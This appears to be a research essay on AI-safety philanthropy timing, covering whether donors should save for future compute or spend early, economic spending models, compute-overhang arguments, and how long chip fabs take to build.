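Saving can still make sense when the price of compute rises steeply, if the donor's investments rise with it. Suppose a donor puts $1 billion, enough to rent 100 megawatts of compute for a year, into ordinary shares that double in value. If the price of compute rises fivefold, the $2 billion will rent only 40 megawatts for a year. If the donor had instead held assets that also rose fivefold, the resulting $5 billion would still rent 100 megawatts.

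R and P then cancel in the formula, leaving only E. The donor can still run better AI systems on the same amount of computing power, but doesn't get 10 to 100 times as much of it. This is a much more modest claim than MacAskill and Davidson's original one, and it holds even if everyone else wants chips at the same time. To do better, the donor needs investments that grow faster than the price of computing power.

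Cotra suggested holding shares in Nvidia or other listed companies that stand to gain from AI, or in the extreme case owning GPUs. The owner could rent the GPUs to commercial customers at first and switch them to safety research later. Shares can be sold for money, but that doesn't help if nobody will sell computing power. A donor who owns GPUs already has the computing power but still needs permission to run the latest models on it, and Cotra thought this might require deals with the AI companies.

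A donor would want to negotiate such a deal early, while the companies still want customers. The donor would then own chips and have a contract for models to run on them, which is close to securing capacity early. Holding shares leaves the donor freer to change plans, but buying them from another investor gives the chip industry no new money and no new orders.

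## The case for spending early on people and organisations instead

Research organisations and political support also take years to build, and they can't be rented at short notice. On 7 August 2026, Manifund argued that a large donor should give away 30% to 50% of their budget before the end of 2029. Spread evenly, that is roughly 9% to 15% of the starting sum each year, compared with about 1.5% under MacAskill's plan.

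Manifund has an interest in the answer because it suggests, among other things, that a donor give $100 million to its own regranting programme, which lets chosen individuals make grants with other people's money. Its main arguments don't depend on that suggestion.

### Other donors own AI shares too

Manifund accepts that AI shares could earn very high returns. It doubts that this helps a patient donor much, because others who expect an intelligence explosion have already invested in AI. Many future donors have most of their wealth in Anthropic or OpenAI.

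Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and account for half of all giving. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from new donors will also have grown tenfold. The donor will then have $10 billion to give in a year when others give $1 trillion, so the donor's share will have fallen from 50% to 1%. The share falls because most of the other donors can't give yet, not because of investment returns, which multiply everyone's money equally.

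A donor's share of total spending is the right measure if each doubling of the total adds the same amount of value. Stein-Perlman expected safety grants to work this way, with an extra dollar worth half as much once the total doubles. The Forethought podcast counts this crowding out by other donors as a reason not to wait, but MacAskill's best answer is probably that AI labour would make returns diminish more slowly. If a foundation could use a trillion dollars' worth of AI systems almost as productively, per dollar, as a billion dollars' worth, other people's giving would matter much less, except by raising the price of compute.

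It is also unclear how much new money will come. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately*, gives a "fairly conservative" estimate of $50 billion a year for all causes. A reader, Marcus Abramovitch, replied that few people who promise enormous donations make them, and offered an even-odds bet that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give away less than $1 billion before June 2027. Fortune (2026) expects most of the newly rich to use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors the tax deduction immediately and let them choose recipients later.

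If the money is only late, the shortage before it arrives will last longer, and giving during the shortage will do more good. If it never arrives, a donor who waits will still have a large share of the total, and this part of Manifund's argument fails.

### Organisations and learning take years

New organisations have to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and earn the trust of staff and outsiders. Donors need time to learn too, a concern MacAskill himself raises. Manifund doubts that anyone can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones and do it well.

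An organisation that starts with a budget of $1 million and doubles it every year will have $8 million after three years and will take almost seven years to reach $100 million. Even if it triples its budget every year, it will need more than four years, about as long as it takes to build a new leading-edge fab. Nick Laing, another reader of Bentham's Bulldog, thought that new lobbying groups usually can't use millions of dollars cost-effectively in their first couple of years.

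Grantmakers are scarce too. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, says a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. The shortage is a problem for Manifund's argument as well as MacAskill's, because a donor who followed Manifund's advice to give away billions by 2029 would also need grantmakers. The first money should probably go to finding and training people who can spend the rest. Bentham's Bulldog, who describes Forethought's staff as colleagues, used to think that saving might make sense but now favours giving soon, before other donors fund the best opportunities. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also predicts that money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it,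 and describes the technology industry's record with windfalls as mixed.

MacAskill already favours early spending that prepares donors for the crucial time. Manifund replies that such spending is hard to separate from ordinary giving, since a grant also builds an organisation that can use more money later. MacAskill could answer that AI workers will make hiring unnecessary. That may well be true for research, but it is harder to see how AI workers would give a new organisation five years of good relations with legislators.

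Some opportunities also have fixed dates. Manifund estimated that campaigns would spend $20 billion on the 2026 US election and probably much more in 2028, and it would like wise leaders to be in office during an intelligence explosion. Money saved until after the November 2028 election can't affect who wins it. Campaigns can absorb a great deal of money, but the $20 billion estimate is little evidence of how many votes an extra billion would change. A commenter on Manifund's post also suggested projects to prepare for nuclear war and pandemics, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter and building pilot factories. These take years, and the commenter expected both dangers to increase as AGI approached.

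A deeper disagreement is about what the money is for. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz thinks money will do far less good later, because by then humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding. Manifund's Carol N suggested that MacAskill disagrees because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. If so, steering towards the best of them could matter more than preventing extinction, and the choices may be clearer once the intelligence explosion has begun.

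Even on MacAskill's view, some safety work can't wait. He suggests that donors could eventually have "some aligned AI" run a foundation. Manifund objects that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Before donors can rely on an AI system in this way, someone has to pay for the work of establishing that it is trustworthy.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

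Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate the best spending schedule. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. The funder has three stocks: money (M), research (R) and influence over AI development (I). Research includes knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Influence includes personal connections and policy.

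Each year the funder spends an amount a on research and b on influence, and invests the rest. With Cook's best guesses for the constants, the stocks change at these rates:

dM/dt = rM − a − b

dR/dt = a^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The investment return r starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Spending is raised to the powers of 0.3 and 0.2 because it has diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget speeds up research by 23%, and doubling the influence budget speeds up the growth of influence by 15%. Existing influence makes more of it easier to gain, so I also appears on the right, raised to its own power. The factor c falls as more groups compete for AI developers' attention. Cook guessed that by 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much.

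The last terms are the rates at which research and influence lose value. Research loses 3% of its value a year as the technology changes. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, for example because the companies where the funder has friends fall behind. For funders who want political support, influence is cheapest early, but much of it will have faded by the time they need it.

Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S:

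S = (γR^0.3 + (1 − γ)I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Here γ is the weight on research. A large amount of one stock can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If AGI arrives at a given moment, the chance that it goes well is Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))). This is an S-shaped curve in which l sets the steepness and S₀ is the preparedness needed for a 50% chance. Extra preparation helps most near the middle of the curve.

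Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so Cook and Corlouer use a log-normal distribution, p(t), which has a long tail of late dates. They fit it to two guesses, such as a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2060. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−0.02t) dt

This is the chance of success averaged over all possible dates, with later successes discounted by 2% a year, mainly because another catastrophe might come first. Money left over when AGI arrives adds nothing to this measure.

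Research speed rises with spending to the power of 0.3, so if a donor's savings grow tenfold and the donor spends ten times as much each year, research goes only twice as fast. Spending a hundred times as much makes it go four times as fast. Steady spending over many years therefore beats a late burst. MacAskill expects AI labour to remove this limit. With a power of 1, ten times the money would buy ten times the research. Cook and Corlouer keep the power constant in their main results and list this as a limitation.

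The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the improvement in U over spending a constant 4% a year, split equally between research and influence.

| 50% chance of AGI by | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 6–8% (6%) |
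| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5–9% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders actually spend no more than 3%. In most cases, the best schedule also gave a chance of success 5% to 15% higher, in relative terms, than spending only the investment returns. A 15% gain on a 28% chance of success adds about four percentage points.

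If safety is hard and AGI is probably decades away, the funder starts on the flat lower part of the S-curve and does better to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part. There is no time to do this if AGI is close.

The spending gap seems to have persisted. By Stein-Perlman's figures, safety nonprofits spend about 1% of the available money each year. Raising that to 5% would require finding good uses for another $4 billion a year.

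### How far to trust it

The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admits spending only five minutes thinking about some of them. Cook later replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and ran the model on random draws from them. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results came from few samples, but they are probably a better guide than the 35% rate, which is best only if AGI comes early and the problem is very hard.

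Cook also guessed the starting sum, estimating that $4 billion of the $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement was committed to AI safety. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. The main model leaves out the risk that donors lose the money they save, but the version with random draws includes it.

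An optional feature, a "fire alarm", comes closer to MacAskill's plan. It signals that AGI is about to arrive and allows a last round of spending. An alarm that lets the funder spend 10% of the money over six months raises U by 36%, even though Cook assumed that doubling the money spent at that stage would produce less than 4% more research. It also raises the best rate of spending before the alarm. However, the alarm calculation is flawed because the exponent on spending changes when the alarm sounds, which makes the relative value of late money depend on whether it is measured in dollars or in millions of dollars. The table above assumes no alarm, so it doesn't have this problem.

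Cook and Corlouer built another model that describes people and organisations more directly. In it, the funder has a stock of capacity, such as skills and trust, that grows by itself and can be used up on urgent work that soon loses its value. The best rate of use in this model is 5% to 10% of the capacity each year for AGI around 2030, and no more than about 3% for later dates. The heaviest use begins after the most likely date for AGI, which one reader found so counterintuitive that they asked whether it refuted the model.

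A log-normal distribution peaks long before its midpoint. If the chance of AGI is 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060, a curve starting in 2022 peaks around 2027, when the chance that AGI has already arrived is only about 13%. A funder who waits until just after the peak will therefore probably still be in time. But the curve gives almost no weight to the first few years, which is a real weakness. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that a higher chance of AGI in those years would raise early spending.

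### Dickens's simpler model

Michael Dickens asked a narrower question in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In his model, donors start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are both uncertain and follow log-normal distributions. If the donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, their benefit is the logarithm of their remaining money. If they haven't, everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

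If there is a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. If the date by which AGI is 50% likely is ten years away, donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that. If that date is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years.

These rates are much lower than Cook and Corlouer's, partly because Dickens's donors want to have money left after AGI. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once. How fast to spend therefore depends heavily on what money can do after AGI arrives. MacAskill disagrees on this point with people who treat AGI as a deadline.

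In reply to a reader, Dickens adapted the model to labour. People could either do safety research or recruit and train others, which increased the workforce by 20% a year. In this version, if the field had 1% of the workforce it needed and the midpoint for AGI was 2050, everyone should recruit and train until 2050. Dickens wasn't sure this version was right. The result supports building the field early, but on these numbers hardly anyone would do research for decades, which is a poor plan if AGI might come in five years.

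### Adding a delay for computing power

Neither model contains a lead time for hardware. Dickens assumes that donors can turn money into research instantly and at any scale. In Cook and Corlouer's equations, spending adds to research or influence as soon as the funder pays, although diminishing returns make it wasteful to spend everything in one year.

To see the effect of a delay, suppose a donor spends a share x of the money now on researchers and organisations. The rest grows fourfold and then pays for compute in the final two years before AGI. Each kind of spending produces a benefit equal to the square root of what it buys. If a dollar held back buys k times as much as a dollar spent now, the total benefit is √x + √(k(1 − x)), which is highest when x = 1/(1 + k).

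With no delay, k is 4 and the donor should spend 20% early. If the donor orders compute at the start of the two-year final period and it takes L years to arrive, the machines run for only 2 − L years, so k falls to 4 × (2 − L)/2.

| Delay between paying and receiving compute | k | Best share to spend early |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20% |
| 6 months | 3 | 25% |
| 1 year | 2 | 33% |
| 18 months | 1 | 50% |
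| 2 years | 0 | 100% |

The effect is small for short delays and very large when the delay is nearly as long as the final period. It also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With Cook and Corlouer's power of 0.3 instead of the square root, the best early share is 36% with no delay and 43% with a one-year delay.

The donor could also order the compute early. Micron's customers put down deposits of about 18% on their guaranteed purchases. On similar terms, each dollar of compute would cost the donor 18 cents now and 82 cents on delivery. Since savings grow fourfold, the donor can cover the second payment by setting aside 20.5 cents today, so the total cost in today's money is 38.5 cents and k is 2.6. Ordering early beats waiting if the delay is longer than about eight months. The best share to spend on people is then 28%, however long the delay, provided the donor orders early enough.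 If the supplier requires full payment in advance, k is 1 and the share is 50%.

A long lead time for hardware is therefore mostly a reason to sign contracts early. It justifies shifting less money to people than the table suggests, because donors who have reserved compute need not worry about the delay.

The same formula shows roughly how much MacAskill and Manifund disagree. Spending 5% early is best if a saved dollar will buy 19 times as much as a dollar spent now, while spending 30% to 50% early is best if a saved dollar will buy between 1 and 2.3 times as much.

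All of this assumes that compute can do good without the people and organisations that early money builds. If each is useless without the other, the two benefits should be multiplied instead of added. The donor should then spend half the money early, whether a saved dollar buys twice as much or a hundred times as much.

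## The case against adding to the demand for chips

A contract for future chips reserves computing power for safety work, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Most of the chips from those factories will go to companies developing more capable AI. If more chips make AI more dangerous, a safety funder that pays for hardware early could add to that danger.

### From orders to factories

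TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) describes first-hand how demand leads to new fabs. The chairman, C.C. Wei, said that TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and with their customers. The latter, mainly cloud companies, were sending a "very strong signal". TSMC had therefore raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It also promised another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei expected to pay for four or more new fabs. He said their schedule would depend on the market.

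Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, and that serving paying customers accounts for at most 27% to 38% of the company's compute spending. If the rest counts as research, safety gets about 4% of Anthropic's total compute. Extra chips that reach the general market would therefore do very little for safety.

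A safety funder, though, keeps the chips it orders. In the earlier example of an order for 1,000 chips placed years ahead, 500 are additional and 500 would have gone to other buyers. The direct effect is that AI companies have less hardware in the year of delivery than they would have had without the order.

The harm comes later, because a production line lasts longer than the order it was built to fill. If the funder buys for only one year, the line can go on making 500 chips a year for other buyers. After a year they have recovered the chips they lost, and from then on they have more than they would have had without the order. Manufacturers might offset some of this by postponing their next expansion, since they would probably have built the same line a little later. The funder can avoid the problem by renewing the order, and paying for it, every year.

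This account weakens the case for Ajeya Cotra's suggestion that donors own GPUs and rent them to commercial customers until safety researchers need them. While the chips are rented out, other users have all 1,000 of them, 500 more than if the donor had bought nothing. Financing a supplier without a claim on its output is even worse.

The argument fails if supply is fixed, because an order then only takes chips from other buyers. But those buyers may not be AI companies. Wei said that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets, and *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) cites a forecast that AI will take 69% of the world's capacity for ordinary computer memory in 2027. If an order for safety research diverts factory capacity from phones and laptops, it adds to the world's supply of AI chips even without new factories.

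A charity's order is too small to speed up AI much or to leave AI companies very short of chips. The objection applies more to governments and AI companies, whose orders are large enough to change factory plans.

### The dispute over compute overhang

More chips could make AI more dangerous by bringing powerful systems sooner or by speeding up takeoff, the transition from the first human-level AI to something far more capable. Takeoff could be very fast if there is a large compute overhang, meaning that developers already have enough hardware to scale up a new method without waiting for more chips.

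OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used this idea in February 2023 to defend building AGI soon. In a passage in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that short timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem and adapt. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's essay, also suggested that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models.

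A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had said he feared. Lovely doubted that Altman would get the money, but even 1% of it would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Lovely argued that cheaper compute speeds up AI without a matching gain in understanding.

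Whether Altman's two positions conflict depends on what makes AGI arrive sooner. Suppose the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. If researchers find a better method and reach AGI two years early, the stock is only about a sixth of what it would have been two years later, so Altman's argument works. If AGI instead requires a certain amount of hardware, and someone builds that hardware two years early, the stock when AGI arrives is no smaller. The extra factories also keep producing, so more new chips are available each quarter during takeoff. The 2023 argument therefore supports faster research on a given supply of chips, but not making more chips.

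*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the argument even in its original form. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might discover much more efficient algorithms, which would let the same hardware run thousands of faster systems. Scarce chips would then slow takeoff only until the AI made that discovery. The page argues that there is a lot of room for improvement, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

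Training also creates an overhang, because the chips used to train a model can run many copies of it once training ends. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but could run it on about eight. On those figures, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies. Reaching AGI sooner doesn't remove this overhang.

People more often raise the overhang as an objection to pausing AI. If governments banned larger training runs for five years while chips kept improving, AI progress might jump when the ban ended. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that this happens only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been without it. They may not catch up, because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*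 looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none.

The objection also doesn't apply to a funder who declines to buy chips. A cap on training leaves the chips in place, but AI Impacts notes that making compute more expensive creates no overhang, because it leaves developers with less hardware to scale up on.

### The build-out since 2025

Altman didn't raise $7 trillion, but he kept pushing for more chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, he said he would like TSMC to "just build more capacity". He also agreed that OpenAI's purchase guarantees could help its partners borrow, and said OpenAI would help with financing. TSMC's larger budget followed nine months later. This is the mechanism Lovely worried about, although OpenAI was only one of many companies asking for more capacity.

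The world's AI computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and May 2026, according to Second Thoughts. This growth badly weakens the 2023 case for haste, which relied on AGI arriving while there was little hardware for it to use.

A defender of Altman could reply that the new chips aren't idle, since demand has outrun supply and rents for four-year-old H100s have risen sharply. But chips in use can be switched to other work. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use. Paying customers account for no more than 38% of the spending, so if the company took every chip away from them, its other work would have at most about 60% more compute. That overhang is modest, and the larger one lies outside the leading labs, which could outbid other users for existing chips.

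The build-out supports Lovely's charge of inconsistency better than it supports a boycott by safety funders. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that extra investment before takeoff significantly speeds up the takeoff if investment hasn't yet reached its maximum, but doesn't change the takeoff's top speed if it has. The hyperscalers expect to spend much more in 2027 than in 2026, so investment has probably not peaked, and more of it could still do harm. However, the hyperscalers will spend this money whether or not safety funders buy chips.

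Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Altman himself was saying that progress inside the labs was faster than he had expected and that the world was not prepared. That is hard to reconcile with a strategy meant to buy time to adapt.

### A model of compute prices and safety

Even if buying fewer chips, or taxing them, changed the price that AI developers pay, it isn't obvious that more expensive compute would make them safer, since they buy compute for safety work too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this question.

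Each developer in the model buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). These produce a level of performance, p, and a level of safety, s:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety improve with more compute. If the last and most important exponent, θ, is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

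A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). In the main version any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance of a safe outcome, σ, is the product of these figures for all the developers. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and everyone pays a cost d if there is one. Each developer therefore maximises

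u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing only its own spending. They compute it by repeatedly updating each developer's best response to the others until the choices stop changing.

If the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. The reason is visible when the two production functions are combined:

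s = (A/B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). If θβ is greater than α, safety falls as developers scale up both, so a higher price that makes them scale both down improves safety. Jensen and colleagues summarise this condition as performance scaling faster than safety, but β > α alone does not guarantee that safety falls. If θ is zero, meaning that more capable systems are no harder to make safe, more expensive compute always reduces safety.

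For a numerical case, take two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, A = 5, B = 1 and d = 0.5. In equilibrium, the spending of each one satisfies

r × Xs = ασ(½ + d)/(1 + s)

r × Xp = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)]

Here ½ is each developer's chance of winning, and ¼ reflects how much that chance improves with better performance. Solving these equations together with the production functions gives the chance of a safe outcome at two prices.

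| θ | Price of compute = 1 | Price of compute = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 91% |

The starting levels depend on the units of performance, so only the comparison across each row matters. In the bottom row, the higher price makes each developer buy 68% less compute for performance and 81% less for safety. The outcome is still safer, because the weaker systems are so much easier to control. Anyone who favours expensive chips for this reason has to accept that there may be much less safety research.

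Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety on certain benchmarks improves as a power law in compute, but they have no measurement of θ for advanced AI.

### When developers differ

A principal, such as a government, might be able to charge developers different prices for compute. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer brings the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100% as the principal likes, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. This result holds only if a disaster would harm the developers and the prize for winning doesn't grow with performance. A small subsidy can make things worse, because the developers keep racing, now with more compute.

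If one developer is better at turning compute into performance, which one to subsidise depends on θ. When θ is low, it is better to help the weaker developer, because helping the stronger one widens its lead and pushes its rival to cut corners. When θ is high enough, it is better to help the stronger one, because it has less need to race. In some cases where θ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither.

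Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the developer that cares more about safety reliably works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is far easier to achieve. If their beliefs differ less, the subsidy can backfire. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried one, because it would cut back on safety more than the cautious one if it fell behind.

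These results are patterns found in numerical tests at many combinations of parameter values, not theorems. None covers a buyer who wants compute only for safety and not to win. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a buyer would behave differently. In the model, each developer can also rely only on its own safety work, whereas a charity would hope that every lab used its discoveries.

The model's most serious omission for decisions about hardware is time. In the model, developers all choose once, at the same time, and any amount of compute arrives immediately at the going price. In reality, orders raise the price while factories are full and lower it once new factories open. If θβ is greater than α, a single order of chips for AI safety would therefore make developers slightly safer at first and slightly less safe years later, perhaps in the middle of takeoff. Jensen and colleagues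 leave a version with several periods to future work.

One charity's order has a tiny effect on the price of chips. With a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 1, an order for a thousandth of the year's supply raises the price by about 0.09%. In the bottom row of the table, this increase adds about 0.002 percentage points to the chance of a safe outcome. How the charity uses its chips should matter far more than its effect on the price.

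### Reserving chips that are already on order

Gan's model offers the best reply in favor of reserving compute, because its safety work requires no extra chips. In the model, a single lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month takeoff, starting with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk, so compute used for it early protects more of the takeoff than compute used late.

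Suppose a regulator makes the lab shift compute from customers to safety, so that customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. At a constant rate, this would raise safety's share of compute from 5% to nearly 15%. If the lab concentrates the extra safety work near the beginning, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Capability research continues at the same speed in both cases, so the benefit doesn't depend on slowing AI down.

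The size of the benefit depends largely on the assumptions. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce that figure to 40%. Assuming that compute does little for safety research would make the benefit much smaller. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before knowing how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That exception could be important because techniques for controlling a model often also make it more useful.

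Gan treats the lab's total compute as given, because labs buy most of it years in advance. The result therefore supports setting aside part of what labs have already ordered, but gives a charity no reason to order more. A charity can't direct a lab's chips, but it could rent existing capacity for safety work. Even then, the customers it displaced would look for chips elsewhere, which would help push up the price and lead manufacturers to build more.

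## How long chip factories, memory and packaging take to expand

Chip manufacturers can respond to a rise in orders only as fast as they can build, and the four views assume different speeds. If a new fab took six months, donors could save their money until an intelligence explosion began and then pay for new chips. If it takes four years, those chips would arrive long after the donors needed them. The delay also determines when an order for safety research would begin to increase everyone else's supply.

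### The stages of a fab project

To build a new fab, a company first needs a site, a design and permits. Builders then put up the shell and the cleanroom, a hall with filtered air where the chips are made. Engineers install about 2,000 machines, called tools, each of which needs around 50 connections to power, gases and other supplies. Before production can ramp up, they must qualify the tools by running test wafers until the results meet the specification.

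Exyte, a company that designs and builds chip factories, estimates that a project takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Permits and design before construction take 6 months in Taiwan and 14 in the United States, while construction takes 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States. Taiwanese crews work around the clock and have enough experience to manage with less detailed blueprints.

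*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a paper for the Georgetown think tank CSET, covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, based on industry records. On average, 682 days passed between the start of construction and the start of production, with averages of 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

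The Taiwanese figures of 19 months and 654 days (21.5 months) cover different parts of the project. Exyte's 19 months include permits and design, while VerWey's 654 days run from the start of construction to production. Exyte's total is still shorter, so it probably ends when the building is ready, before engineers have installed and qualified most of the tools.

Adding Exyte's time for permits to VerWey's averages for the 2010s gives a total of about 27 months in Taiwan and 44 in the United States. These are rough estimates, because VerWey's sample includes many small fabs and fabs for older kinds of chips. The four largest Taiwanese fabs in the sample took 731 days on average, about 11 weeks longer than the Taiwanese average.

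TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave analysts a similar figure in April (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or three to five years from start to full output. The 27-month estimate for Taiwan falls within his range for building, while the American estimate exceeds the top of that range by eight months.

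TSMC's second fab in Arizona suggests that the stages after construction now take longer than the historical averages imply. The building was complete by TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, with tool installation planned for that year. By October the company expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, roughly 18 months or more after it finished the building. If Exyte's construction times are right, VerWey's averages leave only six to eight months for this period. Part of the gap may come from using different end points, because a fab can start production well before it reaches high volume. Leading-edge chips also need more processing steps than most chips in VerWey's sample.

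Even a working fab usually takes three months or more to turn a blank wafer into advanced chips. A wafer goes through some 5,000 steps, and batches of 25 often wait while a lithography tool prints one wafer at a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). Packaging and the remaining work add about two months.

| Stage | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Permits and design, before construction starts | 6 months in Taiwan, 14 in the United States |
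| Building and cleanroom | 13 months in Taiwan, 24 in the United States |
| Delivery of common tools | About 12 months, mostly during construction |
| Installation and qualification, up to volume production | About 18 months or more at TSMC's second Arizona fab |
| Ramp to full output | 1–2 years |
| Making and packaging each chip | About 5 months |

The ramp, on top of the lead times, makes an early start more valuable. Suppose a company commits to a Taiwanese fab at the end of 2026 and starts production 27 months later, at the end of March 2029. Output rises evenly for 18 months until it reaches the planned level, and each chip takes five months to make and package. By the end of 2029, the fab will have delivered the equivalent of two weeks of full output. If the company had committed a year earlier, the fab would have delivered about seven months' worth, or 16 times as much.

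These figures all cover manufacturing processes that TSMC has already developed. The company names its processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. For A14, the generation after 2 nm, Wei put the total time for development, construction and production ramp-up at five to seven years.

Fabs can seem quicker to build than this when the time is counted from the public announcement. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later, according to a transcript published by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. TSMC already has a large complex in Tainan and had probably done much of the preparation before telling investors. A funder who wanted to get an extra fab built would have to influence the decision before that preparation began.

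### The shortage in 2026

TSMC began 2026 planning to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment that year, compared with $101 billion in the previous three years combined. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company raised the budget to $60 billion to $64 billion in July and left it there in October. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, had warned in January that the year's spending would add "almost none" to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027; the money was for supply in 2028 and 2029.

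Lack of money did not hold TSMC back. It had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. By then it had spent $40.6 billion of its budget, so to reach the lower end of its range it would need to spend at least $19.4 billion in the last quarter, more than in any of the first three. Companies often pay for equipment unevenly, but the figures are also consistent with late deliveries.

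TSMC built or converted an average of nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from four previously, according to Tom's Hardware. A phase is a part of a fab site that can start production separately from the rest. By the autumn of 2026, TSMC was building almost 20 factories at once, including packaging plants. A TSMC executive quoted by TrendForce, a market research firm, said the company used to build four or five at a time and that the current number was still too few to meet demand.

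TSMC also raised its forecast of quarterly equipment purchases. By September the forecast was about 1.9 times the previous December's, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Sept. 3)* (2026). Experienced construction workers were also scarce, so even a company with enough money and tools might not be able to start every project at once.

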